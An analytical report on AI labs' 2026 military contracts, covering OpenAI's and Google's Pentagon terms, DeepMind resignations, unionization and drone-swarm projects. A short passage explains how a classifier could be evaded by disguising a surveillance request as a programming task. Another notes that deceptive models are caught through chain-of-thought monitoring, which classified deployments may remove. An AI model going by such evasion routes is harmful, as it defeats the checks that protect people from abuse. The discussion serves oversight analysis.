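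Critics focused on the word "intentionally". A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that it was "the get out of jail free card right there". The government has long maintained that it is legal to sweep up Americans' messages while monitoring a foreigner, which it calls incidental collection. In 2013 James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, denied to the Senate that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, then added "not wittingly". A few months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

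Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on Americans from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not neutral, but he is right that the published clauses don't define the word. The clause on purchased data is also oddly worded for a prohibition, because it records only what the Pentagon "understands" the limit to mean.

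The promise about intelligence agencies is even harder to assess, because OpenAI published no clause containing it. Mulligan said it covered the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that such a restriction would be in the contract, not in a tweet, and that only releasing the contract would settle the matter. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but then told a user on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

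Even if the promise is binding, it may cover less than it seems to. The reporter Jack Poulson found that when OpenAI made the promise, it had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch. The contract doesn't break the promise because Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, but the same person has led Cyber Command and the NSA simultaneously.

### How much the pressure achieved

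Staff and public pressure very probably produced the March clauses. Altman asked for them three days after announcing the deal, and said he wanted to make the point clear because "there was so much focus on this". The influence of employees cannot be separated from that of customers and commentators, because all three groups were complaining that same weekend.

The letter had urged OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the pressure did not get it to do so. The agreement kept the phrase "all lawful purposes" and the weak clause on weapons. It is also uncertain how far the new wording binds anyone. Axios reported on March 3 that the two sides had agreed to it but not formally signed it, and no signed version is public. In September, OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflected the three red lines, but did not mention the March clauses.

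The Pentagon gave OpenAI these clauses within days, although Anthropic had sought similar guarantees on purchased data, according to an Atlantic report cited by Fortune. Officials may have been more generous to a company that had already accepted their main principle, or they may have thought they were giving up nothing, since the new limit on surveillance begins with "consistent with applicable laws". A Pentagon official told Axios the change proved that the fight with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". In July, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth whether he had offered other labs terms he had withheld from Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed again by May. It is unclear whether he replied.

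Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics operations since November 2024, resigned on March 7. She thought AI had "an important role in national security", but wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". Landymore's *Top OpenAI Executive Quits in Protest* also quotes her as calling the issue "a governance concern first and foremost", because OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined".

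Her resignation came five days after the amendments, so it can't have caused them, but it suggests that they had not satisfied everyone inside the company. OpenAI responded by restating its red lines as "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons", which goes well beyond the weapons clause it had published. OpenAI has not visibly changed the clause since.

### A ban in the contract or control of the model

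Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone location records for a million people in Ohio and asks a model to list everyone who attended a particular protest, with their home addresses and places of worship. The request may well be lawful, because the government can buy such records without a warrant.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI, February 27 | OpenAI, March 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the contract forbid it? | Yes | Probably not | Probably, if the office is deliberately tracking Americans |
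| What could stop it? | The contract, or a refusal by the model | A refusal by the model, or a classifier | The contract, a refusal or a classifier |
| Who could notice? | Officials, but Anthropic only through a leak or an outside report | Officials and perhaps cleared OpenAI staff | Officials and perhaps cleared OpenAI staff |

Anthropic's ban covers this request whether or not it is legal. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had built guardrails against such uses into its models, so Claude might also refuse. But if Claude complied, Anthropic would not see the request and could not step in. OpenAI was referring to that weakness when it wrote that other labs had cut back their safeguards and "relied primarily on usage policies". Under its February terms, OpenAI might have noticed the request but would have had little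 contractual basis to object. The March terms give it stronger grounds, unless the office says it was looking for a foreign agent in the crowd and collected the other names incidentally.

Mulligan defended OpenAI's approach in a LinkedIn post quoted by Glover. She argued that people were wrong to treat one usage policy as the only protection against abuse, and that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway". This is a good point, because a model's refusal takes effect immediately, while a contract helps only if someone discovers the breach and is willing to act on it.

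But technical controls can stop abuse only if they detect it. A classifier might well catch the Ohio request if the analyst pastes in the records and mentions the protest. The analyst could instead ask for a program that finds phones present at two places on given dates, then run it on the office's own computers. That request would look like an ordinary programming task, so the classifier and OpenAI's staff would have little evidence of the abuse.

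OpenAI also says it agreed that the Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes and that OpenAI has full discretion over its safety stack. These terms conflict if the safety stack blocks a lawful request, and the published extracts don't settle which takes precedence. Mulligan said the Pentagon's position was "refuse whatever requests you want", as long as OpenAI did not use its policies to govern operations. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later admission that the Pentagon had proposed a clause on "minimal refusal rates".

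Later events have made OpenAI's discretion less secure. Trump's June memorandum bans unapproved changes to military AI, and that ban could apply to an updated classifier. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning about Claude's built-in restrictions could also apply to any lab that enforces its limits by technical means.

To prevent its models from being used in fully autonomous weapons, OpenAI relied mainly on keeping them in the cloud, arguing that such weapons would need a model on the device. This does limit their use, because a drone can't reach a model in a data center when its radio link is jammed. But a weapon can count as autonomous under Directive 3000.09 wherever its software runs. A model in a data center could choose targets and send their coordinates to drones that use other software to fly. According to Glover, an unnamed source told The Verge that much target identification and tracking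 happens in the cloud.

In a leaked memo, Dario Amodei called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder. That seems too harsh a description of the surveillance terms, at least after March 2, because OpenAI then had a written limit that covered purchased data and, by its own account, some way to detect a breach. Amodei's criticism was more accurate on weapons, where the contract mostly repeats Pentagon policy and the cloud requirement stops only some of the uses that worried people.

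### What has come out since

OpenAI's models were not yet running on classified systems a week after the deal, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), so nobody could yet have judged how the safeguards worked in practice. By September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work from Claude to other companies' models. OpenAI has still not published how many requests its models refused or its classifiers flagged, or described any case in which its cleared staff raised an objection.

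In February, OpenAI promised to verify independently that the red lines held. The national security principles it published in July describe a smaller role for the company. OpenAI wrote that it "is not the right institution to oversee government use of AI" and that in some highly sensitive settings its visibility "may appropriately be limited". Government officials would oversee use instead, with audit logs and misuse classifiers added "where the risk warrants". That is a reasonable division of labor in a democracy, but the Pentagon would largely be checking itself.

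The principles also define the red lines more loosely. Mass domestic surveillance now means "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, along with certain abuses such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights. The Ohio request might be allowed if a senior official authorized it, set limits on it and punished nobody on the list. The principles don't require a human decision for each use of force if people have made informed choices about the type of target, the area and the duration. This is close to what Directive 3000.09 already allows. OpenAI maintains that the contract's restrictions, including the one on directing autonomous weapons, are consistent with the principles.

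OpenAI also said in July that it supports legislation on some of the highest-risk military uses of AI. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still raised the question of which uses OpenAI wanted Congress to restrict.

In the contract documents released in September, the government redacted the whole section on OpenAI's oversight. Some of that secrecy may be necessary, since a list of what the classifiers look for would help people evade them. A yearly count of blocked requests, or a statement of who has the final say when OpenAI and the Pentagon disagree about one, would reveal much less.

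## Google's classified agreement and the departures from DeepMind

Google signed an agreement for classified networks in late April 2026, two months after OpenAI did. More than 600 employees had asked Google to refuse, and its terms appear looser than OpenAI's. Several people have since resigned over military work, most of them from Google DeepMind, and the lab's London staff will soon vote on whether to unionize.

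### What Google agreed to

Google has not published the contract, so the public knows its terms mainly from press reports. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. Nolan quotes a sentence under which the technology is not meant for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance at home and "should not" be used for either, with a qualification about appropriate human oversight and control. Google also agreed that it cannot veto lawful uses and that it will adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

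| | OpenAI, as amended in March | Google, April |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional "domestic surveillance" | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction where existing rules require human control | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight and control |
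| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | Google adjusts them when the government asks |

The word "should" weakens the sentence. In a contract, "should not" usually expresses only a hope, while "shall not" creates a duty that a court can enforce. Legal experts told Nolan that the sentence puts the Pentagon under no enforceable obligation. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the company's models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, and that Google's had no such guarantee. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undo the guarantee.

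Even if the sentence were binding, it would allow a lot. "Appropriate" is as undefined here as in Directive 3000.09. The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the sentence would allow a program to watch millions of Americans as long as a suitable person oversaw it.

The clause on safety filters probably matters more. In the example of picking out protesters from a million Ohioans' phone records, OpenAI's March terms gave the company some grounds to object, but under Google's terms the Pentagon office needs only a lawful purpose. If Gemini refuses, the government can ask Google to change whatever caused the refusal, and Bullock reads the contract as obliging Google to do it. Google's contract therefore settles this conflict in the Pentagon's favor, whereas OpenAI's published extracts leave it open.

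Alex Turner, the research scientist who later resigned, pointed out a different safety problem. One way to catch a model deceiving its users is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Google's safety framework discusses this monitoring, which requires trained people who can see the text. Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon had only "API access", which normally means a customer's requests go to the provider's computers, where the provider can check them. Turner guesses that Google instead supplies servers that run inside the military's isolated network and send nothing back. He has no proof, but the Pentagon seems unlikely to send war plans to an ordinary Google data center, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts either. If he is right, the military would have to do the monitoring itself, and it is unclear whether it has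 anyone trained to do so.

### Google's defense

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and plans to continue. A spokesperson told the BBC that Google reviews public-sector work everywhere through a consistent process, which includes checking it against the company's usage policy and AI Principles. The spokesperson added that staff have safe channels for raising concerns and that strict policies forbid retaliation. 王 (2026) relays these comments in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the BBC's report.

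Google could also argue that it had little choice. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Only one lab had refused, and Hegseth had just designated it a supply chain risk. Turner himself listed Google's antitrust troubles and its many government contracts among the reasons it would give in. A company in that position might reasonably decide that refusing would hurt it badly and that the Pentagon would use another model anyway.

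This is a better defense than the one about the review process. Turner objects that Google's 2025 principles require it to weigh benefits against risks, which it cannot do for uses it doesn't know about, and that a contract for any lawful purpose on a secret network hides nearly all uses from the company. He concedes that Google's ethics review can stop a project, because it reportedly led the company to pull out of a Pentagon drone contest, but in that case the reviewers knew what the customer wanted to build.

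### How the objections travelled inside Google

Turner has written the most detailed account of what happened inside the company, but it is partisan. He was already angry with the Trump administration because federal immigration officers had killed two people in January, and his campaign began as an effort to stop Google from serving the agencies responsible. He names the people he thinks failed him, and most of them have not given their side. Others have reported on the petition, the brief and the contract, but Turner is the only source for the managers' assurances and the unanswered messages.

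Turner judged that Google could accept losing a hundred ordinary research engineers but would mind losing a few who were hard to replace. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini project, who had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. On February 26, the day before Anthropic's deadline, Turner posted a message on DeepMind's internal discussion channel calling for the industry to stand with Anthropic. It got more than 125 heart reactions. Turner believed that Google disapproved of organizing in large channels, so he wrote privately to the people who had reacted. Within a day or two, about 250 staff had signed a petition asking Dean to act. On surveillance, the petition asked only for protections for Americans, to match Anthropic's red line, and Turner later regretted asking for so little.

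After Anthropic sued on March 9, the nonprofit Protect Democracy organized a brief from AI researchers at competing labs. The researchers told the court that, as experts, they found Anthropic's technical and policy concerns legitimate. Eighteen people from DeepMind signed, including eight whom Turner recruited. Dean signed too, which was remarkable for someone so senior, because Google stayed silent. Turner urged Google's lawyers to file a brief, arguing that if the government got away with threatening Anthropic, it could later use the same threat against Google. Google didn't file one, though Microsoft did.

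Throughout March, senior managers told Turner not to worry, because Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would, but it doesn't seem to have convinced anyone. If his account is accurate, the managers either didn't know what the company was planning or weren't willing to say. Their assurances may have done more harm than open disagreement would have, because anyone who believed them had no reason to object until it was too late.

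Turner also drafted a 25-page proposal for red lines and a body to review contracts. Over lunch on March 17, he suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On April 1 he sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They didn't answer his first message. When he asked again, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that a response would take months. He reminded the senior staff that the Pentagon wanted its new contract terms in place by early July, offered to fly to London to answer questions, and heard nothing more. He learned from a group chat at 11:45 one night that Google had signed the agreement.

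Turner admits there may be an innocent explanation. Companies don't normally negotiate in front of their research scientists, and the policy staff may have been forbidden to discuss the talks. Still, the chief executive of DeepMind had asked for an evaluation, and its author never received one. An unnamed DeepMind researcher also told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the deal even after it was in the news, because Google had never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed.

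Turner concludes, on too little evidence, that Dean never threatened to resign. He reasons that such a threat would surely have won binding limits in the contract, which has none. But Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could have heard a threat and decided that the Pentagon mattered more.

Turner had no more success outside the company. At a Paris conference on safe and ethical AI in February, he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, for a public statement supporting Anthropic. Russell's association promised to poll its members on whether to issue one. According to Turner, the association never held the poll, and no statement followed.

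### What the proposed review body would have changed

Turner later published a version of the proposal that any company could adopt, titled *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. The first of its two red lines bars a company's AI from being part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable person makes an independent judgment about each attack. The second bars the AI from turning bulk data into profiles of people who aren't already individually under investigation, even if the government bought the data legally.

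A review body of seven would check contracts against these rules. At least four members would be AI researchers, two would come from the side of the company that sells to government (Google Cloud, in Google's case), and one would come from outside AI, such as an expert on the law of war. The chief scientist would appoint them. Contracts for things like translation and logistics could start immediately and be reviewed afterward. Contracts that might involve targeting or profiling would wait up to ten business days, and the body could extend the wait once by another ten. If it missed the deadline, the company could go ahead.

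The body could not block a contract. If it found that one broke the rules, the chief scientist or chief executive could still sign after explaining why in writing. A yearly report to the company's AI staff would include the number of times leaders had overruled the body, but not the contracts involved. To close the body or cut its budget, the company would have to give staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. Turner wanted to make it impossible to weaken the body as quietly as Google had weakened its 2018 principles. He also appealed to the company's self-interest, citing a $42 million verdict against a military contractor over abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison as a reason to have a record of careful review.

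If Google had adopted all of this in March and sent the Pentagon contract to the body on Monday, April 6, the first deadline would have been April 20 and the last May 4. The last deadline would have fallen only a week after the deal became public and two months before the Pentagon's own deadline, so the delay would have done Google almost no harm.

The body would almost certainly have found against the contract. "Should not" doesn't guarantee that a person judges each attack, and the proposal bars a general-purpose model from any targeting or profiling work on a network that the company cannot monitor. Both members from Google Cloud would probably have had to withdraw from the case, since their division sells to the Pentagon. The other five would be enough to issue a finding, but the draft's rules for sending it to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, are flawed. Sending a finding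 about weapons takes the votes of five of the seven members, and sending one about profiling takes six. Taken literally, these rules would let the remaining five send the weapons finding only if they were unanimous, and would never let them send the profiling finding.

Dean would then have had two business days to accept the contract himself or refer it to Pichai. Pichai could have overruled the body and most likely would have, since he signed the real contract over the objections of several hundred employees. Under the proposal, the company would also have rejected "all lawful use" as its standard and demanded the government's legal analysis of each intended use. Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused those terms. Google would therefore have had to either walk away from the contract or break its own rules on the record.

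The proposal would probably not have stopped the deal, but it would have changed who knew about it and who was accountable for it. A senior scientist would have had to approve the contract or pass it on. Staff assigned to the Pentagon project could have asked whether it followed the rules, and if leaders had overruled the body, the company could not have required those staff to keep working on the project. That protection would have covered few people, because most Gemini researchers improve a model that every customer uses and are not assigned to a particular customer.

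The body's one real power would have been to stop Google from removing its tools for detecting misuse. Google could still have adjusted what the model refuses through an ordinary review. The arrangement also depended heavily on Dean, who left Google within five months of that lunch. His authority would then have passed to whichever member he had chosen to chair the body.

### Who left, and what they said

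Turner resigned because of the agreement. He had been thinking about leaving since February, when he realized that Google would probably sign. He believes he would have stayed a few months longer if Google hadn't signed. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and did not move to a rival lab.

René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of Google's Android phones, announced his resignation in June. He called the decision "unavoidable" and said Google's management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026). Mayrhofer did not work at DeepMind, so the objections extended beyond the people who build Gemini.

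Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, left in early October. His reason was the most directly related to safety of the four. He told the BBC that Google's governance was too weak for it to deploy AI responsibly in military and classified settings, or to develop superintelligent AI safely. As he understood it, Google could not veto what the Pentagon did with its models and knew little about it. Kirsch had made a similar argument in an essay before he left. His point is that a company that gives up oversight when a powerful customer asks may do the same when its models are much more dangerous.

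Sofia Liguori had been unhappy for longer, and the Pentagon was only part of the reason. She was a research engineer in London working on AI to save energy in electricity grids. While on maternity leave she learned about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. Google has said the work is not directed at sensitive military uses. After returning in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She told Breese that when she posted news articles containing the word "genocide" in internal channels, the company deleted them for aggressive language.

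She stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and vacation, and formally resigned on October 20. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she did not want to help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". In her resignation letter, she went further, arguing that racing to deploy AI agents in today's world would do more harm than good.

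Dean had left by early August, after Pichai tried to keep him. Turner praised him for honoring his 2018 pledge but acknowledged that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon.

Four resignations are very few for a company of Google's size, though there may be others. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) repeats the BBC's finding that more staff had left or were preparing to. Some may have left without speaking publicly because of their contracts. Liguori's had a clause that permanently barred her from criticizing the company. She spoke anyway, and about two weeks later a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticize it. According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), Google is also looking to amend the contracts.

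No other departure has produced such a clear change. The change makes the public more likely to hear about the next problem at the lab, though it does not limit what the Pentagon can do with Gemini. Google's promise covers only former employees, and Liguori told the BBC that current staff still feared retaliation.

### The London union drive

On May 5, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as their representatives. The CWU wanted to end Israeli and US military use of Google's AI. The staff also asked Google to restore its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the campaign also planned "research strikes", in which staff would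 stop working on core products such as Gemini.

The union announced that 98 percent had voted in favor. Google replied that "there has been no vote to unionize". Both statements were accurate, because only DeepMind staff who already belonged to the CWU had voted. The unions wanted to represent about 1,000 people, but the reported result didn't include how many people voted, so 98 percent could mean 49 people out of 50 or several hundred. The vote was good evidence that the union's members wanted recognition but very little evidence about what other staff wanted.

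Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily on May 20 but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. UK rules gave the two sides 20 working days for the talks, which they could agree to extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition (Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026)). The committee had already published decisions on an earlier application by the same unions over Google UK in November 2025 (Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025)), but Google still had no recognized union in Britain the following May.

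Google had not recognized the unions by December 1, when Steinhorn reported that a ballot of about 1,200 London staff was approaching. She wrote that the unions need only more votes for than against. Organizers hope more than half the staff will vote, in which case as few as 301 votes in favor could be enough. Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right of access (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

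Even if the unions win recognition, staff might not get a say over military contracts. DeepMind's management argues that the unions could negotiate only over matters like hours and holiday pay. The unions' own recognition petition supports this, because in it they ask for bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays" (Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*). The unions may have a better chance of winning a right to refuse certain work than a ban on selling to the Pentagon, because such a right is closer to an ordinary condition of employment. Once recognized, they could also press informally for more. The organizers told Steinhorn that DeepMind can't easily replace its researchers and worries a lot about losing them.

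### Why protest worked in 2018 and not in 2026

In 2018, Google's staff got the company to drop Project Maven by making it embarrassing. A DeepMind researcher who supports the union told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct and came from making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. Maven was an easy target because the contract was small and due to expire, so Google could leave by not renewing it. Leaving also carried little risk of punishment. In 2026, refusing to sign meant risking what had just happened to Anthropic, and several competitors had made signing look normal.

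The protest also drew fewer signatures than the one over Maven, which had more than 4,000. About 600 people signed the letter to Pichai before or around the time of the deal, and the total reached roughly a thousand in the following week. Staff in 2018 had months between the first news reports and the decision on renewal, whereas in 2026 Google had already signed by the time most employees heard about the agreement. A former engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers, and that companies now think AI may be able to replace engineers.

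The kind of product probably mattered too. Maven was a separate project that needed engineers to build tools for drone video, so people could refuse to work on it. The Pentagon now wants the same Gemini that Google sells to everybody, and someone who objects to the military's use of it can refuse only by stopping work on Google's most important product. That is why the London organizers talk about research strikes, and why Liguori, whose own work was on electricity grids, thought she had to leave.

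The staff's reputation had some effect on the Pentagon. The New York Times reported in March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up a military contract in 2018 after protests. According to a former official, the brief supporting Anthropic added to these worries, and some in the administration feared that Google would agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again. Turner takes some of the credit, since he had recruited Dean and nearly half of the brief's other Google signers. The sources are anonymous, but the concern they describe makes sense and may have slowed the talks.

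This kind of influence may have backfired on the staff. An official who worries that employees will pressure a supplier into quitting has a reason to demand a contract that gives the supplier no veto and lets the government have safety filters changed. No report shows that the Pentagon insisted on those terms because of the protests, and it was asking every lab for "any lawful use" anyway. But the employees could make Google look unreliable even though they couldn't make it refuse the work, and Google could reassure the Pentagon by giving up more control.

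## Drone projects: the Anduril partnership and the Pentagon's swarm contest

The classified agreements give the Pentagon general access to the labs' models, and outsiders rarely learn what it does with them. Two drone projects have more specific purposes. OpenAI agreed in 2024 to help the weapons maker Anduril defend troops against drones, and in 2026 several labs offered to help the Pentagon command its own drone swarms. These projects are the closest that frontier labs are publicly known to have come to working on autonomous weapons.

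### OpenAI and Anduril

OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership on December 4, 2024, eleven months after OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses. According to the announcement, carried in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the partnership aimed to help troops "detect, assess and respond to" air attacks. The companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's large library of data about drone threats, then explore using the models to combine urgent data quickly and reduce operators' workload. An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One that OpenAI's tools would become part of Lattice, Anduril's software network, and give operators the information to make better decisions.

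OpenAI employees began objecting on internal forums the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarizes their messages, which The Washington Post saw. Staff asked for more transparency and asked how OpenAI would keep its technology from being used against aircraft with people in them. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer. Others supported the partnership.

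The question about piloted aircraft was reasonable, because the companies' announcement listed "legacy manned platforms" among aerial threats. Executives answered that the work covered only defensive systems. They also argued that democratic governments need the best technology because authoritarian states will build military AI anyway. Some employees replied that the United States arms authoritarian allies too.

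Restricting the work to defense limits the harm, since shooting down a drone usually kills no one. But it does little to keep a human in control, because the case for removing the human is strongest in defense. Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael gave Pirate Wires the example of hundreds of drones descending at night on a base where everyone is asleep, too many for a person to stop. Anyone persuaded by that example has accepted software that fires without human approval, at least at drones. Anduril also develops drones that can carry out lethal attacks autonomously, so the restriction depends on keeping OpenAI's work separate from the rest of Anduril's business.

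In October 2025 the Army chose Anduril as the winner of a competition for counter-drone fire control, the technology that aims weapons at incoming drones (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). It is unclear whether that system used OpenAI's models. Neither company seems to have published test results for their joint work, so the partnership is poor evidence for either side of the argument about military AI and safety.

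### The Pentagon's contest

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, opened a contest on January 13, 2026, together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. The contest is for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or typed orders into instructions for a group of drones. It offers up to $100 million, probably to several winners (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026).

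A specially trained person may now have to pilot each drone or robot boat, but the Pentagon wants any service member to be able to direct a mixed formation in plain English, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the autonomous warfare group, said commanders should be able to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" without clicking through menus.

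The contest was due to run for six months in five phases, and companies had to complete each phase to stay in. They would begin with software alone and later test it on real vehicles. Later phases called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and, finally, "launch to termination". Michael Dodd, the innovation unit's acting deputy director, said the software would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the drones. Donovan called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why, but he did not say that a human must approve each attack.

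On November 19 the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the program, which it links to a plan to give combat units large numbers of cheap, expendable drones (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). It is unclear which companies' software reached this stage.

### Which labs took part

Nearly everything publicly known about the labs' roles comes from Bloomberg, which relied mostly on unnamed people and in a few cases on documents. Reuters could not independently verify the report about SpaceX and xAI (Singh, *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*). Some early reporting was also incomplete. On February 19, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) described xAI as the only frontier lab bidding, apart from a limited role for OpenAI, but Bloomberg later found that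 Anthropic and Google had also submitted proposals.

OpenAI partnered on two successful bids by defense companies. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions. They said it would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026)). Bloomberg also reviewed one of the submissions, led by the vehicle software company Applied Intuition, which placed OpenAI's technology in "mission control".

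SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI also won a place in the contest. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says they are working on the entire project. Their owner, Elon Musk, signed a 2015 open letter warning about autonomous weapons.

Anthropic entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest while the two were arguing over the company's red line on fully autonomous weapons. It was not selected. Bloomberg could not find out why, so we can't assume that the Pentagon was punishing it. A person familiar with the bid said that Claude would translate a commander's intent and coordinate the drones, but would not do autonomous targeting or make weapons decisions (NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*). Anthropic reportedly thought this was compatible with its red line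 because a human could monitor the swarm and stop it. It also proposed joint research with the Pentagon on how to develop and evaluate autonomous weapons safely. Anthropic declined to comment.

Google's proposal succeeded, but the company told the government on February 11 that it was pulling out. The decision followed an ethics review, according to internal records cited in a Bloomberg story that UAS Vision reposted as *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. The records also show that Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing" and that several of the employees involved were disappointed.

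### Four steps from an order to a strike

Suppose a commander tells a swarm of twelve drones to search a coast road for rocket launchers and destroy any they find, but to stay 500 meters from a hospital. A language model translates the order into a search area, a type of target, permission to attack and a zone to avoid. Planning software then assigns eight drones to search and holds back four armed ones. Camera software on one of the searching drones identifies a truck as a rocket launcher. Finally, a person or a program releases a weapon.

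| Step | OpenAI, in its partners' bids | Anthropic, in its rejected bid | SpaceX and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assign and coordinate drones | No | Yes | Yes |
| Identify a target | No | Not autonomously | No reported limit |
| Release a weapon | No | Not autonomously | No reported limit |

If these accounts are right, Anthropic offered its model for more of the mission than OpenAI did, even though the Pentagon was about to cut Anthropic off for being too restrictive. The contents of Google's proposal are not public.

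OpenAI's limit is close to what some customers wanted. Several defense officials told Bloomberg they worried about putting generative AI into weapons, and said it should translate commands, not control how drones behave. OpenAI may therefore have given up very little by staying out of the other steps.

Translation errors can also be deadly, because the rest of the software acts on the translated order. If the model turns "rocket launchers" into "trucks", or leaves out an instruction to avoid a hospital, the drones can kill the wrong people even if everything else works perfectly. If the model translates 99 percent of orders correctly, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 orders is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. Showing the commander the translated order on a map before any drone moves would catch many of these mistakes, provided the commander has time to look.

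### Can a lab hold the boundary?

A good way to confine a model to translation is to limit the instructions it can send. The builder could let it issue "search" and "return" but leave out "attack", and the drones would then ignore any attack order from the model. This is much safer than just telling the model not to send one. But in OpenAI's case, the defense companies leading the bids presumably build the rest of the system, and they could add "attack" to the list in a later update without changing the model. They may also have to, because the contest's final phase runs from "launch to termination", and an orchestrator that couldn't pass on an order to attack would be little use there. OpenAI's model could then relay the order to kill without choosing the target or controlling the weapon.

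A spokesperson said OpenAI's support would stay within its usage policies. That is a weak assurance because those policies let OpenAI approve national security work case by case. The assurance would be stronger if OpenAI had a contractual right to inspect the finished system, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has one.

The cloud-only rule in OpenAI's classified agreement may be difficult to apply to a swarm. AI CERTs, a training company and not a strong source, lists disconnected operation among the contest's requirements, which makes sense given the risk of jamming. Translation could still happen at a command post with a good connection. If a partner runs a downloadable OpenAI model on its own hardware, OpenAI can't monitor the requests or update the safeguards.

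Anthropic had already rejected a cloud-only compromise. Under the proposal, Claude would analyze intelligence before an operation but stay out of the weapons themselves, according to Hvylya, which cites a report in The Atlantic based on a source familiar with the talks. Anthropic concluded that in modern military systems the separation between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient". The swarm contest supports that view, because a model in it may pass on orders from a distance.

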